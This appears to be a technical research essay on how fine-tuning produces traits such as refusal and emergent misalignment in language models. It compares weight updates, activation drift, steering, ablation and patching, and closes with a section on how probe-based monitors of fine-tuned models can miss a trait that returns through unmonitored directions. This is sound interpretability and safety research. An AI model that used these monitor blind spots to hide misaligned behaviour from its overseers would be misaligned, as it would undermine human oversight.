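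The edit deleted everything the weights contained along $d$, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights by around 1%, which is too little to have reversed the edit. The experiment shows that behaviour can return without the old weights returning, but refusal could still have returned along the same direction.

### Refusal may have returned along the same direction

A small update can write a lot along $d$ if it responds to the inputs that occur in practice. With plain gradient descent, a token with input $x$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\, g x^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The pattern $d^\top U$ is therefore a weighted sum of inputs from the training data. Glass and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales the gradients, so this holds only approximately for their models. The original weights are used for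 many things besides refusal, so $d^\top W_{\text{orig}}$ need not match any particular kind of input as closely.

In an invented example, a typical harmful prompt's input has length 1, and the original pattern has length 100 and a cosine of 0.02 with that input. The original matrix therefore writes 2 units along $d$. If the update's pattern has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the same input, the update writes 1 unit. This restores half of the refusal signal, although $\rho$ is only 2% and the cosine between the two patterns could be as low as 0.01.

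Glass and colleagues acknowledge they did not test whether $d$ still mediates the recovered refusals. They expect that it does not, in which case steering along $d$ would no longer suppress refusal. The simplest test would be to ablate $d$ again in the fine-tuned models. If refusals disappeared, the models would still be using $d$, even though fine-tuning barely changed the edit. The Llama models would suit this test well because, if the edit covered every matrix that writes to the residual stream, any component along $d$ after training would have to come from the update.

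A negative result would not show whether refusal uses a single new direction or several. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to check for a single one by re-estimating the refusal direction in each fine-tuned checkpoint, ablating it, and measuring the relative drop in refusals.

There is some reason to expect that refusal could return along another direction. Glass and colleagues estimated their refusal direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may partly represent harmfulness. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions estimated from several such contrasts. Its reference direction separates harmful prompts that a model refuses from harmless ones that it answers. Another estimate from the same contrast had an average cosine of 0.70 with the reference, whereas a direction that separates refused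 harmless prompts from answered harmless prompts had a cosine of only 0.39.

The two directions have a cosine of 0.39, so ablating the reference direction would leave 92% of the other's length. Training on a few hundred refusals might be enough to connect harmful prompts to what remains. This would not require the weights or activations to recover anything along the ablated direction.

### Steering during training

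Preventative steering is another way to look for alternative routes. If fine-tuning instils a trait only by moving the model along the trait's persona vector, adding enough of that vector during training should stop the model from learning the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried this with sycophancy and hallucination in two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model.

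Ordinary fine-tuning on the trait data raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. When Tang and colleagues added three times the persona vector throughout training, sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama but only to 60% and 76% in the Qwen models, and hallucination stayed between 70% and 95%. Much of each trait usually remained, as one would expect if training can also produce it by other routes.

These results aren't strong evidence for those routes. The vector was added at only one layer, and three times the vector may not have been enough. If training favours a shift of eight units and the researcher supplies three, the model can still learn the other five along the same direction. Each result also comes from a single run.

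The hallucination vector had a larger effect on safety than on hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding it during training reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while hallucination remained at 77%. Tang and colleagues suspect that the vector mostly counteracted the loss of refusals caused by the hallucination data. A direction extracted for one trait can therefore control another more strongly, which makes it harder to use a vector's effect to infer how fine-tuning produces a trait.

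Drake and Eberstadt steered the opposite way, subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while training all its weights on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average at the stronger setting, although one might expect the subtraction to prevent misalignment. The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in each of three seeds. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, no higher than without steering.

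This result casts doubt on the idea that pushing against a trait direction can make fine-tuning safe. But the direct account predicts this result for the same reason it predicts that preventative steering works, so the result isn't evidence against that account.

The increase seems to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that ablating the persona direction during training on insecure code reduced misalignment. They attribute the difference to the data. They think the persona is a shortcut that training can do without when the data is insecure code, but part of a distributed solution when the data is medical advice.

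But the interventions differed too. A model can offset a constant subtraction by writing more of $d$, but it can't do this with an ablation, which removes whatever the model writes along $d$ at the affected layers. The code experiment also used LoRA on a 32-billion-parameter model, while the medical one used full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model. Showing that the data explain the difference would require running the same intervention on both datasets with the same model and training method.

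Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model towards the persona while training it on insecure code, and it became no more broadly misaligned than a model steered in a random direction. They conclude that moving a model along a trait direction during training isn't enough to give it the trait, and that broad misalignment depends on the structure of the whole weight update.

That conclusion is too strong. Steering towards the persona during training is preventative steering, so if the vector was removed before the evaluation, both accounts predict no misalignment. The experiment also used only one seed and the 7-billion-parameter model, in which insecure code has little effect even under LoRA. To install a trait by moving along $d$, the training objective would have to favour weights that produce the movement themselves, for example through a loss that decreases as $d \cdot h$ increases.

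Better evidence for a distributed route comes from truncating the weight update. Drake and Eberstadt took the update from full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice and kept only its largest singular components. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more components, and approached the rate under the full update only when they kept many. So a few dominant output directions per matrix could not account for the whole effect, though each component might still add a little along the persona direction.

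The same medical models may have changed partly by an indirect route. The persona direction stood out much more in their activations than in their weight updates, so later layers may have written much of it in response to altered inputs. However, the weight projection does not account for which inputs occur, so updates that write the direction directly in response to common inputs could produce the same pattern.

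### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt propose that the route depends on how far the training task is from broad misalignment in the model's representations and on how much capacity the training method has. Insecure code is far from broad misalignment, so a low-rank update works through the persona, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a specialised mechanism. Bad medical advice is closer, so fitting it leads to broad misalignment even under full fine-tuning.

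This would explain why an update's alignment with the trait direction varies so much between experiments. Much of the support comes from ruling out simpler explanations. One is that more obviously harmful data cause more misalignment, but independent ratings of the data don't bear this out:

| Data for full fine-tuning | Rated harmfulness | Misaligned answers | Dependence of training loss on the persona |
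|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The last column gives the size of the slope of the training loss as one steers the fine-tuned model along the persona direction. It ranks the four datasets in the same order as the misalignment rates do. A random ordering would match one time in 24, and each rate comes from a single training seed. Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope after fine-tuning, when a model that already uses a misaligned persona to give bad advice will depend on that persona, so the match doesn't show that one could predict the route before training.

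Full fine-tuning on code probably doesn't strengthen the persona first and suppress it later, since checks at eight points during training never found more than 0.75% misaligned answers. Misalignment also stayed near 1% or below when large weight changes were penalised to test whether the size of the update was keeping the persona out of use. But the two stronger penalties also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, so those runs can't show whether it would use the persona to learn that task.

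The evidence that full fine-tuning builds a specialised mechanism for insecure code is weak. At the end of training, the model trained on insecure code wrote insecure code 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the model trained on secure code. Their average security scores were 32 and 37, respectively. With differences this small, there may be no specialised mechanism to explain.

Distance is also hard to measure. Drake and Eberstadt say that their geometric measure barely distinguishes medical advice from code, and they treat distance as an intuition supported by the loss slopes. They suggest that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o because code is closer to misalignment in that model, but they can't measure the distance there. Until someone can measure distance before training, the account can be made to fit almost any result by placing a task nearer or farther away.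 It does predict that LoRA on bad medical advice should also cause broad misalignment in their 32-billion-parameter model, but they haven't tested this.

### Removing a direction and adding it back

If a direction carries a trait by itself, removing it from a misaligned model should restore aligned behaviour, and adding it to an aligned model should cause misalignment. A researcher tried both in a small exploratory experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The direction was the difference between the two models' average activations on medical prompts. Because this difference is the activation drift itself, a poor choice of probe can't explain the results.

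| Model and intervention | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, unchanged | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Original, unchanged | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the direction raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. Adding it to the original model did little more than adding a random direction. Both comparisons are very uncertain, because each condition had only 15 questions and one training seed. A Fisher exact test that treats the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the removal and 0.43 for the difference between the real and random directions. Removal probably helped, but the experiment was too small to tell whether adding the direction has more effect than adding a random one.

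The same experiment also tested a more distributed repair, based on research into function vectors, which copies the outputs of individual attention heads from one run into another. Copying 17 heads' outputs from the original model into the fine-tuned one gave safe answers to 27 of 36 questions, compared with 10 after removing the single direction, 3 for the fine-tuned model alone and 30 for the original. Replacing the parts of the model that the adapter changed most also didn't change behaviour the most (the rank correlation was −0.17). This fits an indirect route, in which changed weights matter mainly through their effect on other components. It doesn't rule out a shared direction, because the 17 heads could each contribute part of it.

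### Whether a partial role is enough

Defenders of the direct account can reply that a direction still plays a role when its effect is partial or shared with other directions. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers when its total movement along five trait directions exceeds 9 units, and fine-tuning moves it 2 units along each. Removing one direction reduces the total from 10 to 8 and stops the misaligned answers. Adding 2 units along the same direction to the original model brings its total to only 2, which has no visible effect. A direction can therefore be necessary for the behaviour in the fine-tuned model but insufficient to produce it in the original, even if fine-tuning acts only through trait directions.

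Misalignment returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models after longer training for a similar reason. The refusals recovered in Glass and colleagues' experiments may also depend on a refusal direction, either the old one or another.

This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. If researchers can add another direction whenever the first fails to explain a result, the account no longer predicts that an update will align with the direction a probe uses. They could make it testable again by fixing the set of directions before fine-tuning and predicting how much of the new behaviour would disappear when they ablated the whole set, compared with an equally large set of random directions. A large reduction that the random directions did not produce would support the direct account, even if every individual cosine were close to zero. If most of the behaviour survived, fine-tuning would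 have changed it by a route outside the set.

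## How a probe can detect a change its direction did not produce

Fine-tuning can raise a probe's score even if no update points along the probe's direction. The score depends on everything the earlier layers write to the residual stream, including what unchanged matrices write when their inputs change. So it helps to work out how much of the rise comes directly from the updated matrices' outputs.

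### The direct write and the indirect effect

Consider one matrix that writes to the residual stream. Before fine-tuning it is $W$ and receives the input $x$. Afterwards it is $W' = W + \Delta W$ and receives $x' = x + \Delta x$, because earlier parts of the model have changed too. Adding and subtracting $W'x$ splits the change in its output into two terms:

$$W'x' - Wx = (W'x - Wx) + (W'x' - W'x) = \Delta W\,x + W'\Delta x.$$

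This split is exact for an update of any size. *SPACE* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to study how models that process images can be made to forget a visual concept. Its second term reflects any changes training made upstream of the matrix, including those to the component that feeds images into the language model.

The stream at the probe's layer is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the writing matrices before it. If both models process the same text and fine-tuning left the embeddings alone, the change in the probe's score is therefore

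$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_i w \cdot \Delta W_i\, x_i \;+\; \sum_i w \cdot W_i'\,\Delta x_i,$$

where $i$ runs over the writing matrices. The first sum is the direct write and the second is the indirect effect. Both are linear in the inputs, so one can average them over tokens. If each model processes its own answers instead, the inputs also differ because the words differ, and the indirect effect includes that too.

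Updates to matrices that read from the stream contribute only to $\Delta x_i$, not to the first sum. Paul's adapters changed only query and value matrices, so their direct write is zero. This shows, without computing a cosine, that any rise they caused in a probe's score was indirect.

The definition also puts a mixed term on the indirect side, since

$$W'\Delta x = W\Delta x + \Delta W\,\Delta x.$$

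The weight update adds the term $\Delta W\,\Delta x$ to the output only when the inputs have also changed. This term can be large. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) split base models and their fine-tuned versions at about 60% of their depth and tested every combination of early and late layers within each pair. At the first token on which the two models disagreed, Zhou measured how strongly each combination preferred the fine-tuned model's token to the base model's, in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). On average over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, switching to the tuned late layers increased this preference by 0.76 logits with the base model's early layers and by 2.44 logits with the tuned early layers, so less than a third of the late layers' effect was present with the old inputs.

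For a single matrix and a probe, the direct write is $w \cdot \Delta W x$ on the original model's inputs and $w \cdot \Delta W x'$ on the fine-tuned model's inputs. The two differ by exactly $w \cdot \Delta W\,\Delta x$. The second is worth computing as well, because a small value on the original inputs doesn't guarantee that the update adds little along $w$ in the fine-tuned model.

The mixed term varies a lot between fine-tunes. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the late layers added about as much to the model's preference for its own tokens on maths prompts when they received the base model's inputs (3.43 logits) as when they received the fine-tuned model's (3.28). Zhou also trained pairs of LoRA models on identical answers in identical formats. In each pair, one model learned to respond to format requests written in ordinary words, and the other to meaningless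 codes. The late layers depended more on altered inputs in the models trained with codes, by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, although the updates were nearly equal in size. So even if we know a model's behaviour, training method and target answers, we can't infer how its layers combine to produce that behaviour.

### A two-layer example

Let $p$ be a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let $u$ be another unit vector at a right angle to it. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the first layer, and the update adds $2u$ to the stream. The second layer is unchanged. It measures the stream's component along $u$ and writes 1.5 times as much along $p$, which one can express as the matrix $M = 1.5\,p\,u^\top$. At the end of the second layer the stream has changed by

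$$\Delta = 2u + M(2u) = 2u + 3p.$$

The probe's score rises by 3, even though the update's cosine with $p$ and the direct write are both zero. The entire rise comes from the $W'\Delta x$ term of a matrix that fine-tuning did not change.

The drift has a length of $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, so its cosine with $p$ is about 0.83. Two researchers can both calculate correctly and still disagree, because one who tests the activations will find that the change is strongly aligned with the probe, while one who tests the weights will find no alignment at all.

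It is better to compare the update with the gradient of the final score with respect to the stream after the first layer. Adding a small vector $v$ to the stream at that point changes the score by $(p + 1.5u)\cdot v$, so the gradient is $p + 1.5u$. Its cosine with the update's direction is 0.83, and its dot product with $2u$ is 3, the full rise in the score.

Real layers are nonlinear, so a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and it differs between texts. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this test that isn't limited to matrices that write to the stream. The researchers measure the similarity between a model's activations and a chosen direction, take the gradient of that similarity with respect to each weight of the base model, multiply it by the change in that weight, and add up the results for each component. The sign of the sum shows whether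 the component's update is estimated to raise or lower the similarity. The sum also covers updates to query matrices, which can't be assessed by their cosine with the probe. Sun and colleagues use it to screen many components, then check the most promising by swapping the actual weights.

### When unchanged parts of the model write the trait

The score can rise in at least five ways without an update that points along $p$. In some, $p$ is on the causal path to the behaviour, meaning that the behaviour would change less if the activations could not move along $p$. In others, the movement along $p$ is a by-product.

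In the two-layer example, later layers convert the change. Whether $p$ is on the causal path depends on a third layer. If that layer produces nasty answers when it detects $p$, then $p$ is on the path even though the update never pointed along it. If it responds to $u$ instead, erasing $p$ from the stream would not affect the answers.

The relation between persona and refusal may be a real case of conversion. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal after a "compliant persona" in the model's computation. The cosine between the two directions was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while their cosines with a random direction were at most about 0.03 in magnitude. An update that added 10 units along the compliant persona direction would therefore directly add about −2 or −3 units along the refusal direction. If a refusal probe's score at a later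 layer fell by more than that, the layers between the update and the probe would have to account for the rest.

Fine-tuning can also make existing components that write the trait respond more often. Suppose an attention head writes 4 units along $p$ whenever it attends to a certain kind of word, which it does on 10% of prompts. If an update to its query matrix raises that to 60%, the average score rises by 2, even though the head's output matrix hasn't changed.

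*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) similarly summarises earlier work on emergent misalignment as showing that the directions that control it exist in both the base and the fine-tuned model, but that only fine-tuning makes them reliably active. The paper checks for this by steering the base model with directions that seem specific to the fine-tuned model. If the base model then shows the behaviour, it already had the mechanism for it, and fine-tuning only needed to activate that mechanism.

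In this case $p$ will often be on the causal path, because the head presumably learned during pretraining to write $p$ for some later layer to use. But $p$ could also be a side effect of something else the head writes. Ablating $p$ while the fine-tuned model runs would distinguish these possibilities better than any measurement on the weights.

### When the probe registers new text

If a fine-tuned model writes nastier answers than the original model, and each model processes its own answers, the nasty words alone may account for most of the rise in the probe's score.

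If movement along $p$ appears only after the first nasty word is in the context, it can't have caused that word. It could still help sustain the behaviour, since a model that has started an answer in a malicious tone tends to continue in it.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, provide some evidence on how much of a change in activations the text can explain. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints before and after preference training. After this training the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Let $M_0$ be the earlier checkpoint and $M_1$ the later one, with answers $r_0$ and $r_1$ to the same prompt, and let $\bar{a}(r; M)$ be the average activation over the answer $r$ when model $M$ processes it. Xiao and Aranguri compared two vectors for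 the change in behaviour:

$$v_{\text{text}} = \bar{a}(r_1; M_0) - \bar{a}(r_0; M_0), \qquad v_{\text{total}} = \bar{a}(r_1; M_1) - \bar{a}(r_0; M_0).$$

The old model processes both answers for $v_{\text{text}}$, so this vector can differ from zero only because the answers' words differ. $v_{\text{total}}$ also includes the effect of processing the new answer with the new weights. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across layers. If the effect of the weights were perpendicular to the effect of the text, the text would account for 79% to 92% of the squared length of $v_{\text{total}}$.

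This suggests that the text matters a great deal, but the cosine is weaker evidence for that than it appears. Both vectors subtract the same term, $\bar{a}(r_0; M_0)$. If the three averages in the formulas were independent random vectors of similar size, that shared term alone would give a cosine of 0.5. The observed values are well above 0.5, so the shared term doesn't explain all of the agreement. The cosine also can't detect an effect of the weights that is parallel to $v_{\text{text}}$. If the new weights doubled the difference that the text produces, the cosine would be 1, even though half of the change would be due to the weights.

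It is also unclear what Xiao and Aranguri plotted. Their main text describes the cosine between the two vectors, but the caption describes a cosine between the two checkpoints' activations for harmful answers. If the caption is right, the result provides little evidence about the share for text, because activations from related models have a large common average and would be similar anyway.

The choice of answers also tends to raise the text's share of the change. Xiao and Aranguri selected 150 prompts where the later checkpoint gave a harmful answer and paired each with a harmless answer from the earlier one, so the words in each pair differ about as much as they could. The later checkpoint gave harmful answers only 7.6% of the time on their evaluation prompts, which all combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction. On an average answer, the text would differ much less, and its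 share of the change could be smaller.

The steering results are clearer. Adding twice $v_{\text{text}}$ to the activations of the earlier checkpoint raised its rate of harmful answers from about zero to 29%, whereas adding twice $v_{\text{total}}$ raised it to 19%. So the new weights' contribution to the vector did not help reproduce the behaviour in the old model. The text-based vector also helped identify the training examples responsible. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 of 378,341 preference pairs that best matched it and repeated the training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.9%. Removing 30,000 random pairs reduced it only to 6.7%. A direction that reflects the text can therefore still provide information about what training taught the model.

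### When the probe's direction is a by-product

A large drift unrelated to the trait can project onto $p$ by chance, especially if activations vary mostly along a few directions. With an effective dimension of 100, a random drift of length 100 typically moves a probe's score by about 10 units, up or down, which may be more than the gap in scores between texts with and without the trait. Whether the drift comes from direct writes, indirect effects or both, $p$ isn't on the causal path.

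Narrow fine-tuning in particular seems to produce changes that are easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such changes, and Xiao and Aranguri cite it as a reason to worry that models trained on narrow data have strong activation biases that ordinary, broadly trained models may lack. If a matched benign fine-tune raises the probe's score just as much, the probe has detected the fine-tuning rather than the trait.

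Finally, the probe may detect something that only correlates with the behaviour. Training may have taught the model two things at once, and the probe's direction may represent the one that doesn't affect the behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained probes for harmful behaviour and for how models assess themselves. Each kind of probe worked well on other fine-tuned models, but within a model the two directions had a cosine close to zero, and neither probe reliably predicted the other's labels. If fine-tuning changed both harmful behaviour and self-assessment, the self-assessment probe's score would change, but removing its direction might not change the harmful behaviour.

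*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a probe's score and the model's output can depend on different components of the model. Palit and colleagues approximated the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a large set of sparse features. For each prompt, they traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the logit of the next token. Some features, or nodes, mattered only for the probe, some only for the output, and some for both. They removed each group in turn, on 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the probe's average score and, in parentheses, the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

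| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only nodes removed | Output-only nodes removed | Shared nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing the probe-only nodes reduced the toxicity score by 60% and never changed the next token. Removing the output-only nodes nearly always changed the token but left the score almost the same. In Llama-3.2-1B, for all four concepts, removing the probe-only nodes never changed the next token and removing the output-only nodes always did. However, the truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing in that model, and its score did not change.

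If a fine-tune strengthened only probe-only nodes, the probe's score would rise but the next token would stay the same. The behaviour could also change with no change in the score if the fine-tune strengthened only output-only nodes.

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits encode a concept and generate the output, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They kept only the most influential nodes for each target, so the output-only nodes are ones that had too little influence on the probe to be selected for it. This partly explains why removing them barely affects the probe. There are also about as many shared nodes as probe-only ones, and removing the shared nodes affected both the score and the output. For truthfulness, the shared nodes account for most of the score. A change in one token is also a crude measure of behaviour, because the next word after a prompt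 that contains an insult may have nothing to do with whether the model would write an insult itself. The experiment shows that a probe's score can change without a change in output, but not how often fine-tuning causes this.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes on the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A bias towards answering "human" can't explain the reversed rankings, since it would shift all the answers without changing their order. The models evidently contained information that they did not use in their answers.

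Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. The answers improved on newspaper and textbook material and became inverted on chat messages, while probes on the text itself changed little. Training had changed how the model used the information but had hardly affected whether the information was present. In such a case, $p$ may or may not be on the causal path before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can add it to that path or remove it. A test on the parent model therefore doesn't show whether $p$ is on the causal path in the fine-tuned model.

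### Running both models on both texts

To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the weights, one can let each model answer the same prompts, and then have each model process both sets of answers. This gives four average scores. In this invented example, the score rises by 3.4 when each model processes its own answers:

| | Parent's answers | Fine-tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
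| Parent model | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.8 | 4.4 |

The parent's score rises by 2.2 when it processes the new answers, so the text alone explains about 65% of the total. Switching to the fine-tuned model while keeping the old answers adds 0.8, or 24%. The remaining 0.4 is an interaction:

$$4.4 - 3.2 - 1.8 + 1.0 = 0.4.$$

It means that the fine-tuned model responds more strongly than its parent to the difference between the two sets of answers. (The arithmetic is the same as in Zhou's design, with texts in place of early layers.)

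If the new text accounted for nearly all of the change in probe score, the weight update would have little left to explain inside the model, and a cosine near zero between the update and the probe direction would be unsurprising. The weights must have changed for the model to write different text, but that change could run through any direction that affects word choice. If the fine-tuned model also scored high on the parent's answers, its activations would have changed even without new words, and one could then split that part of the change into a direct write and an indirect effect.

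The 0.8 probably understates the effect of the new weights, because the model may represent malice less strongly after processing several polite sentences than after writing the answer in its own way. This is a reason to report the interaction between weights and text separately instead of adding it to the text's share. Xiao and Aranguri measured only three of the four combinations of model and answers, leaving out the fine-tuned model on the old answers, so their results can't separate an interaction from an effect of the weights alone.

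A check that takes less compute measures the score at the last token of the prompt. Neither model has written anything at that point, so both have processed the same text, and a rise in the score can't come from new words. Finding no rise is less informative, because the trait may only become active once the model is writing its answer.

Repeating the comparison with a benign fine-tune also helps. Fine-tuning can make answers longer or change their format, and a probe may respond to those changes. If the parent's score also rises on the benign model's answers, some of the 2.2 is unrelated to the trait.

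### Removing the direction from the update

To test whether the updated weights need to write along a direction $d$, one can delete that part of the update and run the model again. For every updated matrix that writes to the stream, replace $\Delta W$ with

$$\Delta W_{-d} = (I - dd^\top)\,\Delta W.$$

With LoRA, replacing $B$ with $(I - dd^\top)B$ removes what the update writes directly along $d$. This leaves the parent's weights unchanged, whereas Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the whole matrix. To explain a particular probe's score, $d$ should be the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. If a difference-of-means direction differs from that vector, removing it would leave part of the direct write in place.

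The test should start with the same text as before, so that a change in the answers doesn't affect the score. In the two-layer example, the projection has no effect, and the score still rises by 3. If the update had also written 0.5 units directly along $p$, the projection would reduce the rise from 3.5 to 3.

The fall in the score can be larger than the direct write. Suppose an update writes 1 unit along $p$ in an early layer, and an unchanged later layer writes another 2 units along $p$ in response. The projection then eliminates the full rise of 3. Comparing the fall with the direct write shows how much the rest of the model amplifies what the update writes.

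Next, one can let the edited model write its own answers and measure the behaviour. The possible results are:

| | Behaviour falls | Behaviour persists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on fixed text falls | The update's writes along $d$ contribute to both | The update writes along $d$, but the behaviour doesn't need it |
| Score on fixed text persists | These writes affect the behaviour, but most of the score comes from elsewhere | Both arise mainly by other routes |

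In the bottom right case, $d$ can still be on the causal path, since unchanged components may be writing it. Ablating $d$ from the fine-tuned model's activations tests this, because it removes $d$ whatever its source. If the behaviour survives the projection of the update but not the ablation, fine-tuning works through $d$ indirectly. If it survives both, movement along $d$ at the ablated layers isn't necessary for the behaviour.

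Both interventions need a control that repeats the operation with random directions, preferably ones along which the update is about as large. They also need a behaviour strong enough for a reduction to be measurable. In a related test, Drake and Eberstadt tried to reproduce broad misalignment with only a low-rank part of the full fine-tuning update for insecure code. They call the result inconclusive because even the complete update caused hardly any misalignment in their model.

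The reverse test keeps only $dd^\top \Delta W$, the part of the update that writes along $d$. If that part alone reproduces the behaviour, writing along $d$ is sufficient. If it doesn't, writing along $d$ may still be necessary in combination with other changes, for example when the behaviour requires movement along several trait directions at once.

### Patching activations and weights

Patching can show where in the model an indirect effect arises. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) runs a base model and a tuned model on the same text, replaces one layer's activations in one model with those from the other, and then runs the remaining layers. It measures how much this changes the model's preference for a good answer over a bad one. One can measure the change in a probe's score instead.

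Suppose the score at layer 20 is 3 units higher in the fine-tuned model than in the parent. We copy the fine-tuned model's stream after layer 8 into the parent and run the parent's layers 9 to 20 on it. If the score at layer 20 rises by 2.7, although the copied stream was only 0.2 units further along $p$, then the parent's later layers produced most of the movement along $p$ from the change already present after layer 8. If the score rises by only 0.2, fine-tuning must have changed something in the later layers as well. Repeating this for every layer shows where the change that eventually affects the score enters the stream. The score tends to rise as we copy from later layers, because each copied stream contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so we look at how much it increases from one layer to the next.

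One can also copy only the component along $p$. If this transfers the behaviour to the parent, $p$ is on the causal path. If only copying the whole stream transfers it, the behaviour depends on something outside $p$. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar gap in task accuracy. Copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in the paper's "Fourier plane" raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a low-dimensional part of the difference between the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%. With 16 directions, the patched model reached about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The change was therefore concentrated in a few directions, but not in the Fourier plane.

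Patching activations can't by itself identify which weights caused a change. In the two-layer example, copying the second layer's output from the fine-tuned model into the parent raises the score by 3, although fine-tuning never changed that layer. Sun and colleagues also swap weights for this reason. In the example, copying the first layer's weights into the parent would raise the score by 3, while copying the second layer's would do nothing. If copying a component's activations transfers the change but copying its weights doesn't, the component is passing on or amplifying a change from elsewhere.

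In models trained to follow instructions, Sun and colleagues found that the weights that mattered most were in early components. Attention heads in the middle layers then collected the signal into a direction, and later components turned it into an answer. A probe in the middle layers would therefore detect a direction produced by different weight changes in earlier components. Their scores leave out changes to the key and value weights of attention heads, because they swapped only the query and output weights. They also mostly swapped one component at a time, which misses changes that only work together. Zhou's results suggest that such changes are common in instruction-tuned models.

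Whether a probe detects a change depends on the token position it reads as well as the layer. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgements to weights in the early layers by combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. But from the middle of the network onwards, copying activations between checkpoints transferred the change only at positions after the text, such as those of the question. A probe on the text could have missed the change entirely, while a probe on the question might have detected it in layers far from the weights that caused it.

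## What follows for monitoring fine-tuned models

A monitor has to distinguish models or texts with a trait from those without it. Its probe direction doesn't have to cause the trait, and the weight update doesn't have to point along that direction. But an indirect association between the direction and the trait lasts only while the computation linking them stays in place. In the two-layer example, the probe's score rises because the unchanged second layer turns movement along $u$ into movement along $p$. If the behaviour depends on $u$, a further fine-tune that stops the second layer from writing $p$ would bring the score back to normal and leave the behaviour intact.

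In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's long training runs, misalignment eventually returned through directions other than the 20 latents they penalised, so a monitor on those latents would probably have understated it.

### Detecting, steering and certifying

A direction used to detect a trait must give scores that separate cases with the trait from cases without it, on the kinds of models and texts being monitored. A direction used for steering must change the behaviour when added or subtracted. Certifying that a trait is absent is much more demanding, because a low score is good evidence of absence only if every likely way of acquiring the trait would have raised the score.

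The size of the test limits how much confidence such certificates deserve. If a monitor misses a fraction $m$ of dangerous fine-tunes, the chance that it catches all $n$ in a test is $(1-m)^n$, which falls to 5% when $m$ is about $3/n$. A monitor that catches all 24 dangerous fine-tunes in a test could therefore still have a miss rate of about 12%, and this estimate applies only to fine-tunes like the ones in the test.

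A direction can be used to detect and steer a behaviour even if the model doesn't rely on it to produce that behaviour. An independent researcher compared difference-of-means and logistic regression directions for refusal and sycophancy in several model families. Every direction could steer the behaviour, and nearly all detected it with an AUC of at least 0.91, but ablating them didn't always reduce it. In Gemma-2, ablating the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised refusals by 3 percentage points, while ablating the logistic regression direction lowered them. In Llama 3, only ablating the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy.

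The researcher's explanation is that a difference of means can pick up something that merely accompanies the trait, such as formality or sentence length. The researcher removed the direction of greatest variation within the two classes and estimated the Gemma direction again. Ablating this new version lowered refusals by 17 points. The researcher proposes ablation as a necessity check for every safety probe, and would use the cosine between the two versions of the direction to choose which to ablate. The proposed cutoff of 0.80 sorts all 22 test cases correctly, but the researcher chose it using those same cases.

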